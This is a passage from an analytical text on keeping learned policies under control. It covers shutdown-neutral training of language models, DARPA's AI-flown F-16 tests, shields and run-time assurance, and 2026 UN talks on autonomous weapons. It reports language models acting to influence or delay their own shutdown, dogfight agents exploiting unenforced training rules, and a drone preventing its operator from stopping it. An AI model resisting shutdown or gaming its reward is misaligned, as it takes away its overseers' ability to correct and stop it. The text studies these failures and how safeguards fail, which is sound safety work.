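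Thorstad objects that this hides a loss in performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long run two, an ordinary agent learns to extend the run and collects two, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long run yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5, although both agents get the maximum score for usefulness. The loss has no upper limit, because a neutral agent keeps choosing short runs no matter how many coins a long one would yield. Thorstad suggests finding out how common and dangerous resistance to shutdown is before accepting such a loss.

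*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different problem. An agent that compares only histories of the same length ignores the probability of getting a history of that length. It may therefore plan as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even if its chance of surviving is one in a million.

Cullen and colleagues also tested language models in a situation unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. A neutral agent should not do this. DReST training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The share of prompts on which it was the most likely choice fell further, from 59% to 1% in Qwen and from 53% to zero in Llama, but models that sample their answers would still make that choice in 30% and 23% of cases, respectively.

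Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four language models and compares them with models trained on a conventional reward. DReST lowered the share of answers that influenced shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points in all four. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when the models had little to gain from influencing shutdown, and smaller when they had more to gain, which is when resistance would be most likely in practice.

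## A fighter aircraft flown by a learned policy

If a learned policy is switched off in flight, something else must fly the aircraft to keep it safe. The US military has dealt with this problem in work that began with simulated F-16 fighters in 2019 and moved to a real F-16 in 2022. A learned policy flies the aircraft, and both simpler software and human pilots can take control from it.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

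The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started with a competition. Eight teams spent less than a year building agents for dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft), and the final took place in August 2020. As DeMay, White and colleagues describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator, which used an open-source model of the F-16.

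The simulated aircraft had no real guns. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone that extended one degree to each side of its nose. At a range of 2,000 feet, this cone is about 70 feet across. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second, for distances between 500 and 3,000 feet, as

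(3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

A shot from 500 feet therefore did twice as much damage per second as one from 1,750 feet. An aircraft also lost if it went below 1,000 feet, a limit that pilots call the hard deck.

Early in training, a policy almost never points the aircraft's nose accurately enough to score, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Developers can use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for steps towards the goal, such as getting closer to the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages behaviour the designer did not intend. To train their own practice opponents, they used self-play and a series of gradually harder tasks.

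Heron Systems, a small company, developed the winning agent, Falco. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained it by reinforcement learning for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents. These had different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, so that Falco would not learn to beat only one style of opponent. The magazine reports both that Falco fought billions of dogfights and that it had the equivalent of 30 years' flying experience. These claims can't both be right, because 30 years is less than a billion seconds. Heron also reported at least 4 billion training examples, which are probably single decisions rather than whole fights.

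In the final, Falco fought an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, as saying that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". Five fights are a small sample. If they were independent, a system with a true win rate of only 55% would win all five about one time in 20.

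The conditions also favoured the agent. It received the exact position, speed and heading of both aircraft, which no real sensor supplies. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, which spared the pilot the physical strain of tight turns but was an unfamiliar way to fly. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes DARPA's commentator Justin Mock, who credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability" but said the trials were not definitive about the future of AI pilots.

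Falco's policy was frozen during the trials, whereas Banger could adapt. In the fifth fight, Banger took the combat down towards the hard deck and survived longer than before. This was a sensible place to look for a weakness, since Heron's agents had earlier broken the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations, although Heron had trained that fault out by the final. The five fights lasted only ten minutes in total, so they provide little evidence about whether a patient opponent could find a weakness like the one in KataGo.

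### Why the agents attacked head-on

Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there. Falco won by flying straight at its opponent and shooting from the front. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI, 2020) describes this tactic as difficult and not typical of pilots. GTRI's agent, which came sixth, also learned behaviour that its developers did not teach it.

Two aircraft flying head-on at each other have very little time to shoot. At a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour, the distance between them shrinks from 3,000 to 500 feet in 1.4 seconds. Ben Bell, Heron's lead developer, told Aviation Week that Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, whereas many rivals seemed to do so 50 times a second. When Falco and a rival flew at each other, the rival's nose kept drifting out of line for fractions of a second, and only Falco scored during those moments.

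US training rules forbid these attacks. During training, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot at an angle of more than 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is head-on. The simulator didn't enforce either rule, and Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger said that following the rules had built habits, including discomfort with shots like these, and that the AI exploited those habits.

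Heron did not publish its reward at the time, but Pope and colleagues published theirs, which shows how an agent can learn to attack this way. Lockheed Martin entered their agent, which came second and also beat an F-16 instructor 5–0. The agent had three policies for flying the aircraft and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second.

One of the three policies, the "control zone" policy, had a reward term based on its position relative to the opponent's tail. With its nose pointing straight at the opponent, it got about +1 if it was directly behind and about −1 if it was head-on. For the other two, the "shooter" policies, this term depended only on how accurately the nose was pointing. They therefore earned the same for pointing at the opponent from the front as from behind, and they learned to attack from all sides.

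Calling this reward hacking needs qualification, because the competition rewarded damage and the agents did damage. Whether that reward was right depended on where the policy would fly. Training rules would not apply in a real war, where Banger said it would be welcome for an autonomous aircraft to take such shots. But the same behaviour would be a serious fault in an agent that practises against people in real aircraft, which DARPA planned next.

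### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents from four developers flew the aircraft in December 2022. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board, ready to take over.

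The policy moved the aircraft's control surfaces only indirectly. For example, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a simulation study of the X-62A, used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to request a throttle setting, a roll rate and a load factor (the force of a turn or pull-up in multiples of gravity). The aircraft's flight control system then carried out these requests.

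A policy behaves differently in flight than in simulation, even if nobody retrains it. The ACE team found differences between simulated and real flights, although DARPA reported no major problems. Pope and colleagues had already seen a smaller version of this on the ground, when they moved their finished agent to a different type of graphics chip and its outputs changed by around one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences added up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. They dealt with this by training the policies on rounded numbers. Thompson's evolved circuit depended on its chip for different reasons, but both cases show that testers need to examine a system on the hardware it will use.

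The early simulations also had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, and the team added these before the flights. According to the Defense Department's statement in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the department also trained and tested the agents for compliance with rules on collision avoidance, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire. It did this "in advance of formal verification methods", so the evidence of compliance came from testing rather than proof.

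In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the flights as the first tests of AI against a crewed F-16 within visual range. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have closed that distance in just over a second, leaving a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

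### A policy that changed between flights

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that engineers uploaded new software while the aircraft was waiting to take off, and that pilots could switch between versions of an agent in the air (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024).

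As officials described it, the aircraft flew a series of frozen policies, as with Cursor's coding agent, and did not learn in use. The team could change the policy so quickly because the aircraft's safety did not depend on the policy alone. The X-62A has a system of "safety trips", which disengages the experimental software when the aircraft reaches a limit. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits and dates from the late 1990s, long before the aircraft carried learned policies. An official quoted in Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* said this system allowed engineers to test an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours.

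Human safety pilots could also disengage the AI independently. According to Kohler, they never had to do so during the dogfights, and the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, said the same of the flights leading up to them. This is encouraging, but 21 flights without a takeover are statistically compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 13% per flight, even if every flight had used the same policy. The official accounts also do not give the number of times the automatic trips disengaged an agent. An agent that often reached a limit and was disengaged would be much less reliable than one that never came near a limit, but the safety pilots might not have intervened in either case.

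Officials also withheld the results of the dogfights, citing national security. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters, but did not specify which tests. He could have meant simulations, where the AI consistently beat human pilots, according to Hefron.

Kendall attributed the AI's advantage to speed, saying that a person needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs a microsecond. That exaggerates the difference, at least for Falco, the agent whose control rate is known. Falco made a decision every tenth of a second, so its advantage over Banger came more from accurate aiming than from speed.

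Hefron said the flights were meant to establish that the Air Force could test such agents safely; winning was not their main purpose. Valpiani defined trust in an agent as its ability to achieve the aims of a dogfight while complying with established norms, and acknowledged that some of its behaviour differed from what the team expected. By that definition, a record of broken rules and automatic trips would matter more than a win rate, and both are missing.

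### Limits that training can teach

The simplest way to teach a policy a limit is to penalise it for getting too close. In Pope and colleagues' reward, the penalty for low flying was close to 0 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet, so it took effect well before the hard deck. This made breaches rare but did not prevent them. The 13 versions of the agent that the researchers tested fought 300 times each and lost 30 of the 3,900 fights by flying below the hard deck. The version entered in the final lost none of its 300 fights this way, but its true rate could still be about 1%.

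A designer also has to guess how large the penalty should be. Suppose a win is worth 1. An aggressive policy wins 90% of fights and breaks the 500-foot rule in 20% of them, while a careful policy wins 80% and breaks the rule in 1%. With a penalty of 0.4 per breach, the aggressive policy scores 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82 and the careful one about 0.80, so training favours the aggressive policy. Training favours the careful policy only if the penalty exceeds about 0.53, and the designer doesn't know that number beforehand.

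Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the acceptable rate of breaches instead:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Here the cost counts the breaches in a fight, and d is the limit. A common method trains the agent on reward − w × cost. It raises the weight w while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below, so the designer doesn't have to work out the right penalty. If d is 0.02 in the example, w rises until it passes 0.53 and the careful policy becomes the better choice.

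However, the limit applies to an average. A value of 0.02 permits 20 breaches in 1,000 fights, which may be acceptable for minor rule-breaking but not for collisions. The average also covers only the situations that the agent met in training, so the breach rate can rise when the policy flies a real aircraft. And the agent usually has to commit some breaches before it learns to avoid them.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

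Shielding puts a separate program, called a shield, between the policy and the aircraft. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes how to build a shield from a formal statement of the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. It works both during and after training.

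The shield has to check further ahead than the next step. Suppose that a dive loses 200 metres and pulling out of it loses another 100. A check of only the next step would allow the dive from 250 metres above the floor, because the aircraft would still be 50 metres above it afterwards, but every possible action after that would take the aircraft through the floor. The shield therefore works backwards from the states that break the rule, marks every state from which a breach is unavoidable, and blocks actions that could lead to one. In this example, it allows the dive only from more than 300 metres above the floor.

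If the model is right, this guarantees that the rule holds at every step, which constrained training doesn't do. But somebody has to write a model simple enough for a computer to check completely. That is practical for a few height bands and manoeuvres, but much harder when the aircraft's speed, attitude and fuel, and the wind, change continuously.

The shield can also affect what the agent learns, as human interruptions can. If the shield replaces a dive with a climb and the training data pair the good result with the dive, the agent learns that asking for a dive is fine. This does no harm while the shield is on, but it makes the policy more dangerous without the shield.

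### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance adds a monitor and a trusted backup controller without changing the policy's training. The monitor watches the aircraft while the policy flies, and the backup takes over before the aircraft breaks a limit. The backup can be simple because it only has to return the aircraft to a safe condition, such as level flight.

F-16s already have such a system for human pilots. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, note that flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16s, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness.

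The monitor has to calculate how much height the backup needs. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. The backup takes one second to level the wings and then slows the descent by 20 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 100 metres in the first second and another 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 metres during the pull-up. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 350 metres above the floor.

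Switching at the last moment is disruptive, because the pilot or policy suddenly loses all control. A barrier condition tightens the limit gradually instead. For a minimum height, it can take the form

descent speed ≤ α × height above the floor

With α = 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 30 metres per second at 300 metres above the floor, and at up to 10 metres per second at 100 metres above it. An aircraft that starts at 300 metres and always descends as fast as this rule allows will be about 110 metres above the floor after 10 seconds and 15 metres above it after 30 seconds. The permitted speed shrinks with the height, so the aircraft approaches the floor but never goes through it.

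A larger α lets the policy descend faster but requires a harder pull-up. To stay exactly on the limit, the aircraft has to slow its descent at a rate of α² × height. At 300 metres with α = 0.1, this is 3 metres per second every second, which is gentle. With α = 0.3, the aircraft may descend at 90 metres per second, but it must then slow its descent by 27 metres per second every second, which takes almost three times the force of gravity on top of what level flight requires. If the aircraft can't pull up that hard, the condition doesn't protect it.

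Singletary and colleagues deal with this by defining safety in terms of the backup manoeuvre. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. It counts the aircraft's present state as safe only if the simulated aircraft stays within all its limits and reaches a safe condition within a set time. As the aircraft approaches the edge of this safe region, Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, using a number λ that ranges from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control). With a simple weighted average and λ at 0.5, if the pilot commands a load factor of 8 and the backup commands 1, the aircraft flies at 4.5.

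Guardrails flew on the X-62A in 14 test scenarios over five flights. In every test it kept the aircraft within limits on load factor, height and the boundaries of a permitted area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This was a demanding test, but the flights did not include a learned policy, which might approach a limit in a way that no test pilot thought of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* tested a barrier with a learned policy in control, but only in simulation, and the researchers had to tune the controller's settings to prevent violations. The two results support each other, but neither comes from a flight test that combined a learned policy with enforced limits.

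Engineers can also use several such systems together. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one of two aircraft in formation. Run-time assurance would prevent collisions, the aircraft's safety trips would be another automatic switch, and a human safety pilot would monitor both.

### How these limits can fail

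All these methods depend on correct measurements. If the altimeter reads 20 metres too high and α = 0.1, the barrier condition still allows the aircraft to descend at 2 metres per second when it is at the floor, and the aircraft sinks towards a height 20 metres below the floor. Engineers can compensate for the error by raising the floor, but only if they know how large the error can be.

The methods also depend on a correct model of the aircraft. In the earlier dive, the monitor used a model in which the pull-up slows the descent by 20 metres per second every second. If the aircraft is heavier than expected and the pull-up slows it by only 15, the manoeuvre takes 433 metres instead of 350. A backup that starts 350 metres above the floor then takes the aircraft 83 metres below it, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

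Other gaps appear only when engineers examine the whole system, including its operators. In July 2023 the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how the test team looked for hazards before the flight. They treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections around it would be enough.

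The aircraft clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range and disabled the agent if speed or height went outside set limits. The agent had learned in simulation to stay within limits. It could also disable itself, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. The analysis found that clipping did not prevent unsafe combinations of individually acceptable commands. Clipping also did not depend on earlier commands, so an agent could have swung the aircraft back and forth with growing force while every command stayed within its range.

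The team couldn't easily change the height and speed at which the aircraft disabled the agent, so they could test this mechanism only by flying the aircraft towards its real limits. With adjustable limits, they could have tested it at a safe height by setting an artificial floor. Bowers and Thomas concluded that the protections were effective but imperfect, and that the team had to cover some gaps with test procedures because the design was already fixed. They recommended doing the analysis during design.

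### Why there is no barrier condition for a lawful target

An aircraft can measure its height, speed, load factor and separation from other aircraft, and engineers can write a formula that distinguishes safe values from unsafe ones. Some rules about weapons also take this form. A monitor can check whether a target is inside a permitted area or whether a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, if it has the positions of the target and the friendly aircraft.

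There is no such formula for deciding whether a target is lawful. Under weapons law, the answer can depend on whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, whether they are trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures these directly, and people with the same information may disagree about them.

Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) makes a related distinction between following rules and exercising judgement under uncertainty. Navigating a drone is comparatively easy to automate because maps, no-fly zones and obstacles define the task well. Deciding whether a strike on a particular person would also kill bystanders is much harder, and according to the report, no autonomous drone could do it at the time. The report's figures for image recognition are now badly out of date. Better recognition makes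 some mistakes less common, but it doesn't supply the missing formula, because recognising a truck is only part of deciding whether anyone is allowed to attack it.

A designer could train a network to estimate the probability that a target is lawful and forbid attacks below some threshold. Like a barrier condition, this rule would keep a quantity within a limit, but the quantity would be the network's estimate, which can be wrong about whether the target is lawful. Suppose that 1% of the vehicles in an area are military and the network classifies 99% of both military and civilian vehicles correctly. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it would flag 99 of the 100 military ones and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones as military, so half of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. A monitor that uses the same network would approve attacks on all the flagged vehicles, including the civilian ones.

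The X-62A flights did not test whether a learned policy can choose whom to attack, because the aircraft's opponents were known in advance and its weapons were simulated. The flights do provide evidence about whether such a policy can fly safely near another aircraft.

### The evidence by 2026

The X-62A tests also left out other parts of combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft had no real-world sensors for finding opponents. It also had not faced uncooperative adversaries, jamming or other contested conditions, or flown missions beyond air-to-air combat.

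Later tests closed part of this gap. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to make 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in 2026, with a T-38 jet trainer as the target. The onboard agent therefore used real sensor data instead of the perfect information that Falco received. A parallel project tested stronger constraints to keep agents within limits set by an operator, and the Air Force plans to add radar. The published account doesn't include how many intercepts failed, how accurately the agent tracked the target or how its developers trained it, so readers can't judge from it how reliable the system is.

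The German company Helsing has flown its Centaur agent on the Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. The companies announced in June 2025 that Centaur had flown long-range combat manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire, and that one of the three flights was against a real Gripen D. A pilot was on board and could take back control. This is evidence that a learned agent can work on a front-line fighter, not only on a research aircraft. But it comes from manufacturers with a product to sell, and three flights are too few to establish a failure rate.

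The US Air Force intends to use what it learned from ACE in its collaborative combat aircraft, which will fly uncrewed alongside crewed fighters. Fortune (2024) reported plans for more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed warplanes, with the first in operation by 2028. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025 respectively. These flights are not evidence that a learned policy is ready for combat, because first flights mainly test the aircraft, and an uncrewed aircraft can fly with conventional automation.

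These aircraft will also have no safety pilot on board, whereas every X-62A flight had one. That includes Kendall's flight in May 2024, although FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Anyone who wants to take over an uncrewed aircraft must do so by radio and needs to know what the agent is doing. Bowers and Thomas found that the XQ-58A's remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but that this mode did not always mean the agent was in control. They also found that the pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing.

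## The draft United Nations rule on weapons that change their own mission

A drone may lose its radio link, so people have to control much of what it does through limits they set before take-off. In 2026, diplomats in Geneva tried to agree on whether a weapon may change such limits by itself. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and from 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drafted possible rules for them. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

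The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a working draft known as the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. One clause asks states to ensure that such a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", and gives real-time machine learning as one way a system might modify them. The draft doesn't define mission parameters, but the clause before it lists target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, which are limits a commander would set.

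The clause is a recommendation, because it comes under the words "States should ensure". The draft uses the stronger phrase "It is prohibited" for a few other rules. The whole text was also provisional, since the group had agreed that no part had consensus until there was consensus on the whole.

### What the clause covers

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack air-defence radars inside a 10-by-10-kilometre square for two hours. In flight, the drone learns that radars often stand just outside the square and starts to search there. It has changed a mission parameter, which the clause rules out unless a person intervenes. If the drone only learns a safer route within the square, its parameters stay the same and the clause doesn't restrict this learning.

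The draft rule also covers changes that involve no learning, such as a programmed rule that extends the mission when there is fuel left. It would apply to a system that kept its neural network fixed and wrote new rules into an external memory, as Tablan's did.

Target recognition is a harder case. The drone's order may still read "air-defence radars" while learning changes which objects its network recognises as radars. If the network begins to recognise the weather radar at a civilian airport as an air-defence radar, the drone will attack a new kind of object under the same order. The December draft doesn't settle whether "types of targets" means the words of the order or the objects that the network recognises, so it is unclear whether the drone has modified a mission parameter.

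The word "significantly" caused concern early on. At an online meeting with the chair in January 2026, some observers, a group that included campaign groups and states outside the treaty, objected that the clause would let a weapon make changes as long as these were not significant (Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Small changes can also add up. A drone that widened the radius of its search area by 1% at a time would double the area after 35 steps, and the draft doesn't specify whether to judge each step or the total. But without any such qualifier, a drone would break the rule if it strayed 20 metres over the boundary to avoid a hill.

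### Surprises in a policy that no longer learns

A frozen policy can't break the clause by learning, but it can still behave unexpectedly. The coin-game agent had stopped learning when it ran past the coin, and a weapon could fail in the same way. Suppose its training images showed military trucks mostly in columns and civilian trucks mostly alone. The network might learn to recognise columns. A weapon sent to attack military trucks could then attack an aid convoy without leaving its assigned area, exceeding its time limit or modifying any parameter.

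Other clauses of the December draft deal with such faults.

| Subject | What the clause would do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | rule out use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires | "prohibited" |
| Scale | restrict target types, duration, area and number of engagements | "should" |
| Deactivation | let people deactivate the weapon in time, or have it destroy or disable itself | "should" |
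| Testing | test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand its limitations | "should" |
| Modification | review changes with a significant impact on targeting or expected effects | "should" |

The prohibition on unforeseeable effects is the broadest of these because it applies whether or not the weapon learns in use. But it refers to what international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already requires, so it does not specify how well people must be able to foresee the effects.

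Limits on scale reduce the harm from a fault that nobody has foreseen. If a weapon picks a wrong target in 2% of its engagements, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 10% in five engagements and 64% in 50. In practice the errors may not be independent, because drones with the same frozen policy have the same fault and could all make the same mistake in an area full of whatever confuses them. Even then, a limit of five engagements would allow at most five wrong attacks.

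A time limit is weak without a limit on area, because a drone that flies at 40 metres per second can be 72 kilometres away after half an hour. Both limits work better if run-time assurance enforces them, but the draft doesn't require this.

A state can satisfy the deactivation clause with either a weapon that people can switch off remotely or one that disables itself in time. The second may be the only workable method when an enemy is jamming the radio. The clause doesn't cover how the weapon was trained, so it doesn't address the problem in the rogue drone story, where the drone could score more points by preventing its operator from stopping it.

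Tests are useful to the extent that they resemble real combat. A weapon's opponents have a strong reason to look for whatever confuses it, as KataGo's adversaries did, so tests against an ordinary enemy would overstate how well the weapon performs.

### How the clause changed during 2026

The UN's disarmament office lists a new rolling text of 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September (UNODA, 2026). On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty described the July draft to the group on behalf of Human Rights Watch (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). She said paragraph 36 included assurances that only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters. That is stricter than the December wording, which let a system make insignificant changes itself, but Docherty was summarising the paragraph and may have left out a qualifier.

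During that week the chair proposed new wording, which delegates debated as paragraph 38C. In an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel quotes the paragraph's key phrase, "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Under this wording, a person could permit a change without making it. Delegates then disagreed about whether someone has to approve each change when it happens or can approve a range of changes before the mission.

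Israel's delegate objected that updates within limits set in advance can be lawful even when no person is involved at the time. Israel wanted the clause to forbid only modifications that would violate humanitarian law. China's delegate feared that the chair's wording would require constant human control after activation.

Israel's objection has some merit, since a jammed drone may need to recalculate its position many times a minute, and no one could approve each correction. But Israel's alternative would be much harder to check. Investigators can tell from a log whether a person authorised a change. To decide whether a change would violate the law, they have to make the legal judgement for which no formula exists, and a weapon that made the change alone would have had to make that judgement first.

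Human approval can also become a formality. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites accounts of Lavender, a system that generated lists of human targets for Israel's forces in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the system had a reported error rate of 10%. At that speed, one person can approve 180 targets an hour, of which about 18 would be errors if the operator caught none. Lavender only recommended targets, but an operator approving a stream of changes to mission parameters would be in a similar position.

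On the evening of 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate stated for the record how Turkey understood paragraph 36D. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey took the paragraph to allow a weapon to act autonomously, for example in self-protection and navigation, as long as it stays within mission parameters that a person approved beforehand. Turkey would have had little reason to say this unless 36D still restricted how a weapon could change its mission parameters, so the text probably still contained some form of the clause that evening.

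Turkey's reading fits the drone that finds a safer route, but self-protection is less clear. A drone can protect itself by flying lower or releasing decoys, but if it also shoots at whatever threatens it, it is choosing new targets. If the commander's order allowed only radars, an attack on a vehicle that had fired at the drone would be outside the authorised parameters, even if the designer called the function self-protection.

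### What the adopted report kept and lost

The report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) describes an autonomous weapon somewhat differently from the December draft. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the new description, which covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system. The chair explained before the adoption that the decisive factor is what the system can do, rather than the purpose it was designed for.

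The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. A weapon counts as autonomous if they give it only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which objects to attack. This distinction matters for weapons that learn, because a drone sent against one formation might look like an ordinary guided weapon but would have the capability that the description covers if it could switch to another formation by itself.

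According to Human Rights Watch, the final version of the report removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, which all bear on learned policies. Mexico's delegate had welcomed most of these terms two days earlier. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of the session on 2 September, Mexico also asks for tests that reflect how unpredictable real combat is.

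When the chair presented the report the following week, he described a remaining requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. A neural network could meet this requirement if thorough tests showed what it would do, even if nobody knew why. For a frozen policy in familiar conditions, knowing what it will do may be enough. When conditions change, people who don't know what the network relies on can't tell whether their test results still apply.

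The text's wording on legal reviews probably became stronger. In December, it said that states "should" carry out legal reviews and testing. Some observers at the January meeting wanted to make both obligatory, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) repeated that demand in March. By 4 September, Turkey had listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those containing the word "must". Turkey added that it took "must" to refer only to obligations a state already has, so the stronger word may not change what every state does.

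### Anticipating a weapon's effects

No one can predict everything a learned policy will do. Singapore's delegate told the group that the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction. A state assesses a weapon's effects based on its normal, intended or expected use in combat. Every weapon has some uncertainty. A shell, for example, can land off target.

However, people know how a shell's errors are spread. If half the shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, a commander can estimate the danger to a house 200 metres away. A learned policy's errors may have no such pattern. The policy can be accurate on thousands of trucks but wrong about every truck of a certain colour, and nobody can tell which colour from an average error rate. So Singapore's standard is reasonable, but a state needs much more evidence to meet it for a learned policy.

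The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is stricter, and has argued since 2021 that states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In the September debate, its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. The ICRC treats the limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to deactivate the weapon, as a minimum that states must always apply, but it doesn't propose a maximum area or time.

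It also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a house becomes a lawful target when soldiers use it and normally stops being one when they leave, and a sensor may not be able to detect that they have left. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Together, these two rules would remove the need for many of the judgements that a learned policy is least able to make. They wouldn't protect the aid convoy in the earlier example, because there the network misclassifies a civilian object as a military one.

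### Whether limits set in advance are enough

Several states argued that people can exercise enough control before they launch a weapon. Israel's delegate listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon as means of control. Sari (2026) supports part of this argument by describing how armed forces choose targets. They narrow a large pool of candidates in stages, using operational and legal criteria, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon makes only the last part of the choice.

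Singapore gave air defence as an example. A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and comes into view 14 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, too little time for a person to assess it and intervene. Limits set in advance are the only practical form of control. They are also relatively safe in this case, because very few civilian objects approach at that speed.

The argument is weaker for a drone that circles over a town for hours. Norway's delegate pointed out that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Suppose there are no civilians in an area when the mission starts, and that a group of them enters at random about once every ten hours. For a mission of t hours, the chance that civilians arrive before it ends is

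1 − e^(−t/10)

The risk is 1.7% for a ten-minute mission and 18% for a two-hour one. A commander who can't reach the weapon can reduce the risk by keeping the mission short, so advance limits may be enough if they are tight. In this debate, however, China wanted to remove the limits on duration and area from the text and keep only the limit on target types.

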